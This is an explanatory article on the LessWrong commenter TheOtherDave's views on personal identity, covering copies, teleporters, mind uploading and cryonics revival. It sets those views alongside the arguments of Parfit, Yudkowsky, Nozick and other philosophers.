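# TheOtherDave on personal identity: copies, continuity and mind uploading in LessWrong comments

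## Who is TheOtherDave, and what was the argument about?

TheOtherDave is the pseudonym of a commenter on LessWrong, a forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where people discuss reasoning and the long-term future. For several years TheOtherDave argued there about personal identity, the question of whether a duplicate of someone, a scan of their brain running on a computer, or even whoever gets out of their bed tomorrow is the same person as the one here now. They answered that people judge how closely such beings resemble one another, and care about the resemblance to different degrees. They held that there is no further fact about identity that is independent of how people define or value things.

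TheOtherDave wrote two posts and nearly 7,000 comments on LessWrong, the latest from 2017. Neither post is about identity. One, from around 2011, compares the words "rational" and "optimized", and the other, slightly older, shares a link about making money from cures for procrastination. TheOtherDave's views on copies and uploads therefore have to be gathered from replies. These are hard to work from because they respond to other people's examples, often in those people's vocabulary, and the exchanges stop when one side loses patience. In January 2014, for example, an opponent gave up after rephrasing the same point several times. The fullest statement of the view is a reply to a reader who asked, in the thread under Jacob Cannell's post *Resurrection through simulation*, what should happen if a copy came out slightly different. TheOtherDave warned that a precise answer would be long, then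 wrote one. The reader responded that it did not really answer the question.

TheOtherDave's view also shifted over time, so the date of a comment matters. In about 2016 they returned to a conversation after three years and found that they cared "less and less" about preserving whatever part of the self depends on idiosyncratic judgments, such as an opinion of a television series.

The earliest long exchange is in a "Welcome to Less Wrong" thread, where newcomers introduce themselves. A user called xxd argued there that an exact copy is a second person, and that killing the original (the person who was copied, in the body they already had) is still killing. The commenters mention the video game Modern Warfare 3, released in November 2011, as current, so the exchange probably took place in the months just after. Cannell's post followed in 2012, according to *You Only Live Twice*, a later paper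 on reviving the dead by simulation. In 2013 TheOtherDave joined the comments under Yudkowsky's older post "Timeless Identity", where Mark Friedenbach was arguing that a person does not survive if their mind's processing stops and restarts. More threads on uploading and on freezing the dead came in January 2014, including one under a post that offered $500 to anyone who could talk its writer out of a cryonics subscription. Some of TheOtherDave's clearest formulations come from that month and from the return visit of about 2016, well after the arguments that first prompted them.

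### Exactly alike, or one and the same

Philosophers use "personal identity" for several loosely related questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In everyday speech, a person's identity is roughly what sets them apart from others, or how they see themselves. The LessWrong argument was about persistence, meaning what has to be true for someone at one time and someone at another to be the same person.

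Much of the confusion comes from the word "same", which has two meanings. Derek Parfit, the British philosopher whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped most later discussion, explained them with billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike, which philosophers call *qualitative* identity, without being one and the same ball, which they call *numerical* identity. If someone paints a white ball red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball.

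Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies this to people. Suppose you have a twin who matches you molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious states. You live if somebody kills the twin, but if somebody kills you instead, that looks much worse from a self-interested point of view, though the twin's survival may be some consolation. Chalmers concludes that having the same organization as a person is not enough to be that person. Most theorists therefore look for some connection between the earlier person and the later one, but disagree about which connection counts.

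- **Physical continuity:** a person lasts as long as the same brain or living body lasts, even though its matter turns over.
- **Psychological continuity:** a person lasts as long as later memories, intentions and traits of character grow out of earlier ones and resemble them.
- **Causal continuity:** a person lasts as long as each state brings about the next in an unbroken chain, whatever material carries the chain.

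In ordinary life nobody has to choose between theories of survival, because one brain carries a person's memories and each of its states causes the next. With uploading, the theories lead to different conclusions. The philosopher Eric Olson notes that if psychological continuity is what it takes to go on existing, the person in the computer would be you. If survival instead takes an intact brain or organism, that person is somebody new. Many of TheOtherDave's opponents and allies started from the pattern view, which is related to the psychological account. On this view, a person survives wherever their memories, personality and ways of thinking continue, regardless of what they run on.

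### The teleporter, and Parfit's conclusion

Parfit's best-known case shows how these accounts differ. A Scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording the exact state of every cell. The recording travels to Mars by radio, which takes three minutes, and a Replicator there builds a matching brain and body out of new matter. The person who steps out remembers pressing the button on Earth. According to the psychological account, this person is the traveller, but the physical account implies that the traveller is dead.

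In a second version, an improved Scanner leaves the body on Earth unharmed. The person who walks out of the booth on Earth seems plainly to be the traveller, and the one on Mars a copy. In this debate, a copy is a person produced by duplicating someone's body or mind. Many people infer that the person on Mars was only a copy in the destructive version too, and so that the original machine killed every traveller who used it. Parfit presented this argument without endorsing it.

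His own position was that the question can be empty. Someone who knows everything about the bodies involved and how the minds relate may still ask "but will it be me?", even though there may be no further fact left to find out. He supported this with a case of division. Suppose a surgeon could transplant each half of a patient's brain into a separate body, and either half could carry the patient's memories and character. If only one transplant succeeded, most people would say that the patient had survived. If both succeeded, there would be two people, and they could not both be numerically identical to the patient, since they are not identical to each other. Yet the patient's relation to each of them would be the same as if the other transplant had failed, so it would be strange to say that the patient had died.

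Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is *psychological connectedness* and *psychological continuity*, not identity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links that are strong enough from day to day. A woman of eighty may have few direct links with the child she was at six, but an unbroken chain of day-to-day links still joins them. Unlike identity, connectedness comes in degrees, which is one reason why replacing identity with connectedness changes the questions people ask.

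Holden Karnofsky, in *What counts as death?*, describes the idea in everyday terms. He thinks of himself as constantly being replaced by a new person who shares his personality, relationships and projects, and whom he cares about much as he cares about friends. If someone vaporized him and made a copy elsewhere, he would call it teleporting and wouldn't mind. He relies more on connectedness than on continuity, and says these thought experiments once unsettled him but no longer do. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that someone can hold the view and still plan for the future.

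### Yudkowsky's "Timeless Identity"

A second source for the LessWrong threads was a long series of posts on quantum mechanics that Yudkowsky published in 2008. One of them, "Timeless Identity", drew out what the physics implied for survival. The argument starts in an earlier post, *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*, where Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine two helium atoms in a balloon instantly trading places. Most people think something real has happened, even though the result looks the same. According to quantum mechanics, the configuration is the same one as before, because the theory describes a helium atom here and a helium atom there and attaches no label to either. Experiments can detect the difference between a world with such labels and one without.

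If atoms have no individual identities, being made of the same atoms cannot be what makes someone the same person. Yudkowsky used this argument against Parfit, who imagines a series of cases in which scientists replace 1% of a person's cells with exact duplicates, then 50%, then 99%, and asks where along the way the person stops existing. Yudkowsky answered that "replacing" matter with identical matter is not an event. Parfit's imagined reductionist calls the question empty, but Yudkowsky wanted the firmer answer that the person lives and nothing happened. He also held that the Scanner that spares the body on Earth produces two originals and no copy.

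In the rest of the post, Yudkowsky considered what does persist. He wrote that a brain never exactly repeats its state, so nothing carries over from one moment to the next at the most basic level. But a pattern at a much higher level, in the synapses and firing neurons, stays nearly constant, and each stage causes the next. He had not quite given up on the idea of continuity of consciousness, and he offered this as his best guess about it.

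The physics refutes an intuition many people have when they first hear about the teleporter, that survival requires the same matter. It is a weaker objection to philosophers who defend physical continuity. Chalmers describes the demand for exactly the same matter as an extreme view that perhaps nobody holds, and a defender of physical continuity can say that a living body continues through a complete change of atoms. The body on Earth has maintained itself by breathing and eating, while a machine assembled the one on Mars an hour ago, and that difference in history does not depend on particles having individual identities. Yudkowsky also needs the claim that this kind of history does not matter to survival, which is a claim about persons more than about particles.

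TheOtherDave reached a similar practical attitude without relying on physics. In the thread under *Resurrection through simulation*, they called quantum identity irrelevant. They wrote that if theirs turned out not to have lasted through the previous 42 years, they would be about as confident as before that they had been themselves all that time.

### Why these readers treated it as a practical question

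"Timeless Identity" ends by advising readers to sign up for cryonics, the practice of cooling a person's body or brain to the temperature of liquid nitrogen after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. The preferred method, vitrification, turns tissue into a glass-like solid to prevent damage from ice crystals. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that cryonics cost between $300 and $2,000 a year. He argued that a well-preserved brain keeps everything that a night's sleep keeps, so someone who expects to wake up tomorrow has no special reason to doubt that a revived patient would be the same person. He said that people who did not see this declined to sign up and died. The comparison depends on whether the preservation is good enough for a future intelligence to read the person's mind off the frozen tissue, which is an engineering question that no theory of identity can settle.

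Revival might also mean being run as software. In *Quantum Mechanics and Personal Identity* Yudkowsky extended the comparison with sleep to a computer model built from the frozen brain a hundred years later. This is uploading, which means scanning a brain and running the result as software. In *destructive* uploading the scan destroys the brain. In the version Chalmers describes, the brain is frozen, then its neurons and their connections are recorded layer by layer and loaded into a simulation. *Nondestructive* uploading leaves the brain intact, but it would take imaging fine enough to capture individual synapses at work, and Chalmers saw no such technology coming soon. People therefore widely expected destructive uploading to come first, and a cryonics patient has already been frozen.

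For someone with a cryonics contract, the teleporter roughly resembled a procedure they might one day undergo. Friedenbach, a member of the cryonics provider Alcor, wanted his contract to forbid reviving him by uploading, because he was not convinced that the result would be him. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, took the opposite side, presenting brain preservation followed by uploading as a cure for death. *PSA*, a notice about a rule change at the Cryonics Institute, told readers who had been putting off the paperwork that they could greatly improve their chances in thirty seconds by asking a relative to have them frozen. Chalmers leaned towards thinking that he would survive a destructive upload, but said that he would still hesitate before undergoing one.

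TheOtherDave was calmer about the stakes. They told one worried correspondent that the question made no practical difference for now, since there was no cloning machine to refuse. But Cannell's post raised a case that even Yudkowsky found hard. Cannell imagined a future superintelligence rerunning a stretch of human history, constrained by all the surviving evidence, until the simulated people matched the dead ones. The only link between a dead person's brain and the new one would be the traces that person had left in the world. Yudkowsky replied that someone can believe in uploading without believing that a separate causal process that happens to produce the same pattern continues the same consciousness. He would not call the question meaningless until he understood exactly how it was meaningless. TheOtherDave did not call it meaningless either, and allowed that the recreated person might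 be somebody else in some meaningful sense. But if that person behaved as TheOtherDave would and had the experiences TheOtherDave would have had, they were not sure why they should care.

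## What makes a future person "me", and is there a fact about it?

TheOtherDave's long reply in the thread under *Resurrection through simulation* starts with a copying machine and three people. A is Dave sitting down in the copier, B is Dave standing up from it a moment later, and C is the copy, who stands up at the same time as B. The question is which of them, if any, is "me".

TheOtherDave stipulated that A is "me". It seems obvious that B is too, but they wanted to know why. Their answer was that they expected B to be very similar to A, though they noted that this could turn out false. Learning that a duplicate exists might change someone as deeply as having a child sometimes does, or the scan might alter the brain. They added that they may not be the same person as before their stroke, and that they had less in common with their two-year-old self than with the stranger they were writing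 to.

On reflection, TheOtherDave found that they rely on a cluster of features to judge whether two people are the same: shared memories, personality, physical make-up such as DNA, and being in the same place. No single feature is necessary or sufficient. They used the label F(x,y) for the mental comparison that combines the features. It measures how well a person at one time matches a person at another on each feature, with some features weighted more than others. If the result passes a threshold, they judge the two to be the same person, and otherwise different people.

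TheOtherDave never put numbers on F. The weights in this table are purely illustrative, with a threshold of 0.55.

| Compared with the original | Memory (0.4) | Personality (0.3) | Body (0.2) | Location (0.1) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesiac | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | Same person |
| Same body, someone else's memories and personality | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | Different person |
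| Upload with memories and personality intact | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | Same person |
| Upload with half the memories missing | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Different person |

With these weights, a person can lose any one feature completely and still pass, since the score would be at least 0.6. No feature is enough alone, because even memory contributes only 0.4. But the verdicts are sensitive to the settings. If the threshold rises to 0.65, the amnesiac counts as somebody else and memory becomes necessary.

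TheOtherDave expected B to pass, and so expected to get up from the machine. If the copier works well, C passes the same test, so B and C both count as "me". If it works badly, C is a different person. TheOtherDave said they would base practical choices, such as how to split their money, on their confidence in the copier.

The reader had asked whether someone should expect to experience being an imperfect copy "slightly less", or not at all. F measures degrees of resemblance but then reduces them to a yes or no, so the faulty upload in the table counts as a different person because it falls 0.05 short of the threshold. Parfit's psychological connectedness keeps the degrees, and a view based on resemblance arguably should too.

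### Does F explain anything?

The reader objected that all the complexity was now hidden in F, which nobody knows. The table supports the objection, since every verdict in it depends on numbers that someone had to choose. TheOtherDave agreed that the contents of F were unknown and said that finding them was a problem for cognitive science, but had some ideas about what F includes. Gradual change makes people more willing to see one thing persisting. So does physical similarity, although people also accept large changes of appearance. TheOtherDave mentioned colour phi, an illusion in which a dot of one colour flashes, a dot of another colour flashes nearby, and people see a single dot that moves and changes colour. Small variations in the display destroy the effect. Memory also matters, but people still see Sam as Sam when he loses his memory.

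People can also disagree about who someone is. TheOtherDave imagined their mother developing Alzheimer's disease and no longer recognizing them as her child, while they still thought of themselves as her child. Someone with amnesia might feel no connection to "this Dave person" but still accept other people's word that they are Dave.

The reader also asked whether they ought to revise their own F to match everyone else's. TheOtherDave doubted that people's functions differ much. They argued that recognizing two perceptions as the same thing is a complex evolved ability, and that two people are about as likely to do it in significantly different ways as they are to digest food differently. The reader agreed about familiar cases, but expected adults who encounter cloning or uploading for the first time to react in more varied ways. Some would treat every copy as the original for all practical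 purposes, while others would reject certain kinds of copy or give the original special value. The reader saw F as more like a value or a habit, which people can choose to change.

The reader has the stronger argument here. Memory, personality, body and location nearly always go together in ordinary life, so a shared mechanism could lead people to agree about ordinary cases and still give them little guidance once a machine separates these things. In the LessWrong threads, many people with similar interests reached opposite conclusions about the same imaginary machine.

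TheOtherDave did not think people's functions had to agree, though. Suppose that by one person's function, Dave got up from the copier twice, and by another's, he got up once, along with somebody who resembles him. Both people agree about who stood up and what those people are like. TheOtherDave asked why they should also need to agree on how many times Dave got up, and could think of no reason except a belief in some further fact, beyond the people and their properties, that one of the two might be getting wrong. Likewise, a person who gave the body a weight of 0.5 and memory and personality 0.2 each would score the intact upload at no more than 0.4 and call it a stranger, without disputing anything about how it works.

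The reader said this was exactly their fear. They did not understand consciousness and wanted to be very sure before letting anyone clone them. TheOtherDave conceded that if each person has an individual consciousness that arises in some unknown way, C might pass every test and still lack it. Nothing TheOtherDave had said addressed that worry and, as far as they could tell, nothing else could. But they argued that the same worry applies to staying in one's chair, since a person's consciousness might vanish in the next five minutes, or might have vanished five minutes ago without anyone noticing. This is a good reply to someone whose only concern is a hidden essence, but it is less effective against someone who believes that an intact brain carries consciousness forward, because the person in the chair keeps their brain and the copy gets a new one.

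The reader did eventually change their mind, for a different reason. They had been troubled by a theory that each moment of experience stands alone and memory only creates the impression of a lasting self. It seemed to follow that yesterday's happiness was no more theirs than a stranger's, and that false memories could supply anything of value in life. While drafting a reply, they realized that nothing in physics marks a self as the same one over time. Each momentary self connects to the earlier ones because it remembers being them. But people also extend through space without being fundamental objects, and nobody finds that disturbing. The reader concluded that a self can extend through time in the same way, moved towards the pattern view, and said they would now agree more readily to uploading or cloning. They still found conscious experience partly mysterious.

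The reader was converted to the pattern view more than to F, because their reasoning relied on memory, which TheOtherDave had treated as one feature among several. That reasoning also raised a problem for F as an account of how people recognize themselves. Nobody can compare their earlier and later selves from outside time, so B cannot inspect A and has only present memories of having been A.

### Three separate claims

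Near the end of that exchange, TheOtherDave wrote that our judgment of preserved identity "is all there is". This combines a psychological claim, that people decide who is who by weighing many kinds of resemblance, with a metaphysical one, that no further fact makes those decisions right or wrong. Elsewhere TheOtherDave added a claim about value, that people are not mistaken whether or not they care about continuity.

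One of these claims can be true without the others. People recognize gold mostly by its look and weight, yet a lump of metal either is gold or isn't, so showing that people judge identity by resemblance does not show that resemblance is all there is to identity. There might also be no further fact about identity even if F described human psychology badly, for instance because most people believe in souls and judge accordingly. And someone could accept that a further fact exists but not care about it, which is close to TheOtherDave's attitude to the recreated people in Cannell's scenario. Evidence about F therefore gives little support to the claim that there is no further fact. TheOtherDave's main argument for that claim came later.

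### A reader of the archive in 2034

In January 2014 an opponent asked another commenter, trist, to imagine someone erasing trist's memories and putting in new ones, perhaps another person's. The resulting person would share no memories with trist, and only an unbroken chain of causes and computation would link the two. The opponent asked whether trist would expect to experience what this person experiences. TheOtherDave asked whether this was a different question from whether one is willing to consider the future person to be oneself. The opponent confirmed that it was. TheOtherDave replied that in that case they did not know what the question meant, and were not sure that it meant anything.

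To explain, they imagined going through the procedure themselves, and gave the resulting person a name, D, and a date, 2034. D comes across the conversation in the LessWrong archives and wonders, "Am I the same person as TheOtherDave?" The argument that follows has four steps:

1. D's own experiences and memories are the same whether the answer is yes or no.
2. Nobody else would observe any difference either.
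3. If no observation would differ between two answers, there is nothing for either answer to be right or wrong about.
4. So the question has no true answer. What D says depends only on which model of identity D uses.

TheOtherDave argued for the first two steps and drew the conclusion, but did not separately defend the third step. When the opponent kept reading the argument as one about outside observers, TheOtherDave insisted that they meant all observations, including inner ones. They even accepted that if they adopted a model in which they and the opponent were the same person, despite sharing no memories or cells, they would not be wrong about that either.

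The opponent replied with the case of destructive uploading, in which TheOtherDave walks into the machine and either wakes up in a computer or stops having experiences. The opponent argued that only one of these descriptions would match what TheOtherDave went through, even though an experiment might never show which. TheOtherDave asked what the person who wakes up, X, would experience differently in the two cases. If X's experiences would be identical, and X would just be right in one case and wrong in the other, TheOtherDave was "profoundly indifferent" to that kind of rightness. The opponent answered that X's opinion was irrelevant because the question concerned the person who walked in, and then gave up.

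Both were partly right. The opponent had correctly identified the third step as the weak one. Suppose someone sneezed alone in a forest a thousand years ago and left no trace. No future observation depends on whether it happened, but most people would say that it either did or didn't. The absence of a detectable difference is therefore not enough to rule out a fact. TheOtherDave had been more cautious in the earlier thread, where they mentioned that they might be a Boltzmann brain, a brain that random fluctuations of matter have assembled with false memories. They could not disprove this, but set it aside because nothing supported it and it was simplest to assume that they were the person who had sat down at the desk that morning. Those are reasons to disbelieve the hypothesis, but they don't show that it has no truth value.

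The uploader case does not establish a fact either. After the scan, only X could be having TheOtherDave's later experiences. TheOtherDave therefore goes on experiencing if X is TheOtherDave, and stops if X is somebody else. The opponent's two outcomes restate the disputed question in terms of experience without giving a reason to think it has an answer. There would be a real difference in what happened if the upload had no consciousness, but both sides were assuming that somebody wakes up.

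The opponent suggested settling the matter by inferring the outcome from a model of consciousness and a record of events. People often learn this way about things they cannot observe. A theory of consciousness might earn support by correctly predicting which brain states come with experience. But to help here, it would also have to predict whose experience it is, and it is unclear what evidence could support that prediction.

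TheOtherDave's case would have been stronger with Parfit's argument that "will it be me?" is an empty question once someone knows all the physical and psychological connections. That argument doesn't require all facts to be detectable. The example of the person sneezing in the forest shows that an undetectable fact is possible, but it is clear what a sneeze consists of. Someone who believes in a further fact about identity has to say what that fact consists of. Believers in souls have an answer, but most people in these threads did not want to rely on souls.

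In *Contrastive Underdetermination Resolution, with Application to Cryonics Revival*, the cryonics writer Perry starts from the position that science cannot determine whether a person survives as a copy made of new material. He argues that someone considering revival can still choose rationally, and that the best choice is to accept survival through a copy. If TheOtherDave is right, however, there is no hidden answer to worry about, and people only have to decide what they care about.

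### Identity as something people value

TheOtherDave compared continuity of experience with the history of an artwork. Some people care about the difference between an original painting and an identical copy because the original has existed continuously, even though they don't think the painting has experiences. TheOtherDave didn't object to this, but personally placed little value on that kind of continuity.

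The comparison shows how someone can value continuity without believing in a hidden essence. The painter touched only one of the canvases, and a collector who cares about that cares about something real. Similarly, a brain has a continuous history and an upload has a different one, and a person can care about this while agreeing that nothing further makes one of them "me". But the example also counts against TheOtherDave's argument about D. Even if the two canvases were identical and all records of their origin were gone, so that no observation could distinguish them, there would still be a fact about which one the painter painted.

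People can also withhold concern from their own future selves. TheOtherDave could imagine deciding to stop saving for retirement because 70-year-old Dave is "a completely different person" with no claim to the money. But they said they cared considerably about their future selves, including uploads. They did not put much weight on these reactions. When they imagined hearing that they had six weeks to live, they pictured themselves feeling relieved and rather joyful, though they doubted they would really react that way.

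TheOtherDave's comments from about 2016 suggest how much change they would tolerate. They disliked peppers before the stroke and liked the taste afterwards, which was startling but did not disturb their sense of self. They would have reacted similarly to learning that they were an upload and that a glitch in the reconstruction had changed the dead Dave's opinion of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* from mediocre to good. Karnofsky goes further. He thinks his identity has already changed enough, at least a few times, to count as most of the way to death, and he suspects that he therefore fears death less than most people do.

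Another commenter in the 2012 thread had a preference that is harder to accommodate. They cared about anticipation, which means expecting to have a future experience oneself rather than predicting that somebody will have it. If they were selfish and had no chance of "continuing into" the upload, they would not bother with uploading. A collector's preference is about something definite, a painting's history, but this commenter's preference seems to be about the fact that TheOtherDave denies. If there is no such fact, the preference is either mistaken or has to be reinterpreted as being about something else, such as an unbroken brain process. Someone replied that such apparent preferences may be rationalizations of intuitively appealing but incorrect decisions. Saying that people value what they value does not settle which preferences they would keep if they accepted TheOtherDave's view.

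In a 2013 exchange, TheOtherDave applied the same approach to humanity as a whole. The opponent held that people who became uploads would lose their humanity by definition, because hunger, thirst and tiredness largely define human beings and a mind without them would want different things. TheOtherDave agreed that an upload lacking whatever defines humanity would not be human, but called this more or less a tautology, and said that if those experiences matter, engineers should build uploads that have them. The opponent replied that this would not help, because simulated wood can undergo simulated burning and still isn't wood.

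TheOtherDave did not find the opponent's definitions useful but was willing to use them for the sake of the conversation, and asked what followed from them. If one upload reliably simulates wanting what a human wants and another does not, is there any reason to prefer creating the first? The opponent would still have to answer this after calling both uploads software. The question moves the argument from what uploads are to which features of human beings are worth keeping.

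The opponent offered a starker case, in which someone copies all of humanity into a computer and then kills everyone outside it, and asked whether it would matter that source code somewhere still encoded the same desires. TheOtherDave said that code nobody ever ran might not matter, but that running minds would make a huge difference. Some things would survive and others would not, and TheOtherDave's verdict would depend on what they valued about humanity. They compared this with ageing from 18 to 80, saying that whether the 18-year-old has been destroyed or has merely turned into an old person depends on how the ageing goes and on what one values about the 18-year-old. People face this every day, and mostly accept that they continue to exist as long as certain key attributes last.

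The opponent replied that losing any part of humanity was unacceptable, and TheOtherDave thanked them for clarifying. But ageing is a poor match for the opponent's scenario in one respect. An 80-year-old has lost much of what they were at 18, though nobody killed the 18-year-old. In the scenario, the people outside the computer are still alive after the copying, and then somebody kills them. Another commenter objected on this ground, saying that having backups of the victims would not make the murders less heinous.

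## If you are copied, which one will you be?

That objection assumes the victims are dead. About two years earlier, in the "Welcome to Less Wrong" thread, TheOtherDave had given xxd a more complicated answer about a single victim. In their view, when a machine copies someone perfectly, with no difference in information between the original and the copy, there is for an instant one person in two places. A moment later the two have had different experiences and are different people, though both are "me". TheOtherDave then imagined setting up a device, before the copying, that would kill TheOtherDave exactly once. They wrote that in that case they die, they have killed themselves, and they continue to live.

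They granted that this is a confusing way to talk, because nobody is used to life and death working like that. xxd followed the reasoning but rejected the first step. xxd held that the original and an exact copy are two people from the start, and that only something like a permanent wireless link between their memories could make them parts of one person. xxd also doubted that a perfect copy is possible, since the two bodies would have different quantum states. TheOtherDave replied that xxd's own quantum states had changed over the past year, and xxd still believed they were the same person as before.

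TheOtherDave and xxd partly agreed about the killing. If somebody duplicates a person and kills the original, TheOtherDave said, the original is dead. TheOtherDave would also say that the killer has killed the person and that the person has survived, and expected xxd to accept the first of these two claims and reject the second. xxd did reject the second, comparing the surviving copy to a counterpart in another branch of a quantum universe, whose survival would not help the one who died.

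The commenter APMason offered a tidier version. Copy A and Copy B are both Person X, and if someone executes Copy A, then Copy A is dead and Person X lives on as Copy B. People talk about books this way when they say that a fire destroyed a copy of *Middlemarch* but *Middlemarch* survives. But nobody would add that the fire destroyed *Middlemarch*, whereas TheOtherDave says that the person died as well as survived. To avoid a contradiction, the "person" who died has to be the individual, and the "person" who survived has to be the pattern.

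xxd had practical questions too. If one of the two commits murder, are both guilty? If one fathers a child, is it the child of both? APMason wasn't sure about punishment, since the innocent one had not committed the murder but would have done so in the same circumstances, and might be dangerous. TheOtherDave regarded the law as a separate matter. A court might hold them responsible for what their six-month-old did, without parent and child being one person. They could also have given xxd a more direct answer. Once the two have separated they are not each other, so the second has neither killed anyone nor fathered a child. Only what happened before the copying belongs to both.

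### How two people can both be "me"

Saying that both are "me" creates a logical problem. In the copier example, if B (Dave getting up) is A (Dave sitting down), and C (the copy) is also A, then B is C. This inference requires only that numerical identity is symmetric (if C is A, then A is C) and transitive (if B is A and A is C, then B is C). TheOtherDave accepts both premises but denies the conclusion, so their "is" cannot mean numerical identity.

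The question can be about resemblance. TheOtherDave's function F can match A with B and A with C without matching B with C. The table uses the same illustrative weights and 0.55 threshold as before, for a copy with a biological body.

| Pair | Memory (0.4) | Personality (0.3) | Body (0.2) | Location (0.1) | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C, a minute after copying | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | Same person |
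| B and A, thirty years on | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | Same person |
| C and A, thirty years on | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | Same person |
| B and C, thirty years on | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | Different people |

After thirty years apart, B and C can each be similar enough to A to count as A, but too different from each other to count as the same person. TheOtherDave wrote in about 2016 that "(Me + likes peppers) ~= (Me + dislikes peppers)", using the sign for "approximately equal". Two things can each be approximately equal to a third without being approximately equal to each other.

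The first row is more awkward because B and C resemble each other almost completely a minute after the copying, so F should count them as the same person, but TheOtherDave says they are already different people. The original description of F doesn't help, because there F sorts people into buckets, and if A shares a bucket with both B and C, then B and C share a bucket too.

TheOtherDave seems to be using two standards. In a reply to xxd, they gave the strict one, that different information constitutes different people. By that standard B and C immediately become different people, but A and B are different people too, which TheOtherDave accepted. In another thread they remarked that in ten minutes somebody very like them would take over their life on Earth, and that they, as they were at that moment, would no longer exist. They considered this normal and were comfortable calling that later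 person "me", which is the loose standard. "Both are me" uses the loose standard, and "they aren't each other" uses the strict one. The position is consistent, but it is less surprising than it first sounds, because by the strict standard nobody survives from one moment to the next, whether or not they are copied.

Some philosophers keep the language of identity but revise the assumptions behind it. Theodore Sider, in *Asymmetric Personal Identity*, questions whether personal identity has to run in both directions. In his example, Nighttime Mitty fights crime and can truly say that he lived a boring suburban life earlier in the day. Daytime Mitty doesn't know that Nighttime Mitty exists, and would be wrong to say that he will fight crime that evening. If Sider is right, B and C could both have been A, and it wouldn't follow that B is C. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, accepts the conclusion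 that TheOtherDave denies. He imagines a person and a duplicate lying unconscious side by side, and claims that the same person has both bodies and will experience both awakenings. He models this on a person whose brain a surgeon has divided, who he says has two unconnected fields of awareness at once.

### Nozick's closest continuer

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), looks at first like a more formal version of F. It also weighs several dimensions, and Nozick allowed the weights to differ from person to person. A later person is A if their characteristics grow out of A's, they are close enough to A, and nobody else is as close or closer.

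The last condition makes the difference. Nozick illustrated it with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove into exile. Suppose a few members reach Istanbul, keep meeting, and believe all the others are dead. They can reasonably say they are the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that a larger group has been meeting in America the whole time, so they were an offshoot, even though nothing about their own meetings has changed.

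The theory counts B as the original person in the copier case, because B has the same body in the same place and C scores slightly lower. If the scan kills B, C is the original person because no other successor is as close. If two successors are equally close, as when each half of a patient's brain goes into a new body, neither is the patient. F, by contrast, compares C only with A, so if C passes in one of these cases, C passes in all of them.

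Nozick's theory keeps identity one-to-one, which gives xxd a single person to own the house and stay married after the scan. It also matches most people's reaction to the machine that leaves the traveller unharmed on Earth. But it makes C's identity depend on events that C may never hear about. The traveller who steps out on Mars is the one who left Earth if the machine on Earth destroyed the old body, and a new person if it failed to. TheOtherDave cared about what the person on Mars is like, and would have had little interest in whether that person counts as the one who left Earth.

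### Expecting to be in two places

Someone about to be copied can't use a theory that only sorts people afterwards to work out what to expect. TheOtherDave said in 2012 that when they imagined being uploaded, their intuition was that they would get up from the machine and die of cancer, and also that they would get up and live in a digital utopia. They saw these as two separate centres of experience, both of them theirs.

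In the 2013 discussion with Friedenbach, TheOtherDave tried to make this seem ordinary. Suppose TheOtherDave and their husband both believe that someone will paint a blue dot on one of their foreheads, chosen at random, during the night. Between them, they expect to see a dot in the morning and also expect not to, and nobody finds that strange. Now suppose a powerful AI duplicates TheOtherDave in their sleep and paints a dot on one of the duplicates. TheOtherDave thought it equally reasonable to expect both to see a dot on waking and not to see one.

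Friedenbach, who held that a mind has to keep running without a break to survive, said the cases were not alike and offered another. A researcher arrives at the house, scans TheOtherDave's brain without harming it, starts a simulation and goes virtual bowling with it, while TheOtherDave and their husband go to the beach. He asked what the probability was that TheOtherDave would end up bowling *instead of* at the beach. The commenter lavalamp predicted that TheOtherDave would say 50%.

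TheOtherDave gave one probability for reaching the beach, which traffic or a breakdown might prevent, and another for the equipment working. If these were 0.9 and 0.8, for illustration, TheOtherDave would expect to go to the beach with probability 0.9 and to go bowling with probability 0.8. lavalamp pointed out that the probabilities add up to more than 1. "Of course they do," TheOtherDave answered. Probabilities are limited to a total of 1 only when the outcomes rule each other out, and going to the beach doesn't stop anyone from bowling. The sum, 1.7, is the average number of outings to expect.

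Someone who divides their expectation equally between future selves gets different figures from the same facts. The chance of bowling is 0.8 × ½ = 0.40. If traffic has nothing to do with the scanner, the chance of the beach is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 0.54, because the original is the only future self when the scanner fails. The remaining 0.06 is the chance of being stuck in traffic.

TheOtherDave defended their sum by comparing it with waking up tomorrow and waking up on Friday, which most people expect with probabilities that add up to nearly 2. lavalamp pointed out that the comparison was flawed because one person will remember both mornings, but no single person will remember both the beach and the bowling. TheOtherDave then returned to the example of couples. If one spouse plans to bowl and the other to swim, the probability that one of them will bowl plus the probability that one of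 them will swim is more than 1, though neither spouse will do both. There are also two people after a scan, except that beforehand "they are both me, so I get to answer for both of them". lavalamp found this coherent and thought that the two of them agreed about what would happen.

In another thread, TheOtherDave compared duplication to the Necker cube, a line drawing of a wire frame that seems to face sometimes down and to the left and sometimes up and to the right. They expect to see both cubes, but never at once. They conceded that the comparison is imperfect because a viewer can switch between the cubes, while each person is tied to one body after a duplication.

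The commenter Dentin disagreed. With one copy on Mars, Dentin expected a 50% chance of waking up on Earth. If the replicator jammed and made 99 copies, the chance would fall to 1%. If Dentin had been promised a single copy and the machine made 99, Dentin would expect 50% and learn afterwards that the true figure had been 1%. In TheOtherDave's view, the chance of staying on Earth does not depend on how many people appear on Mars.

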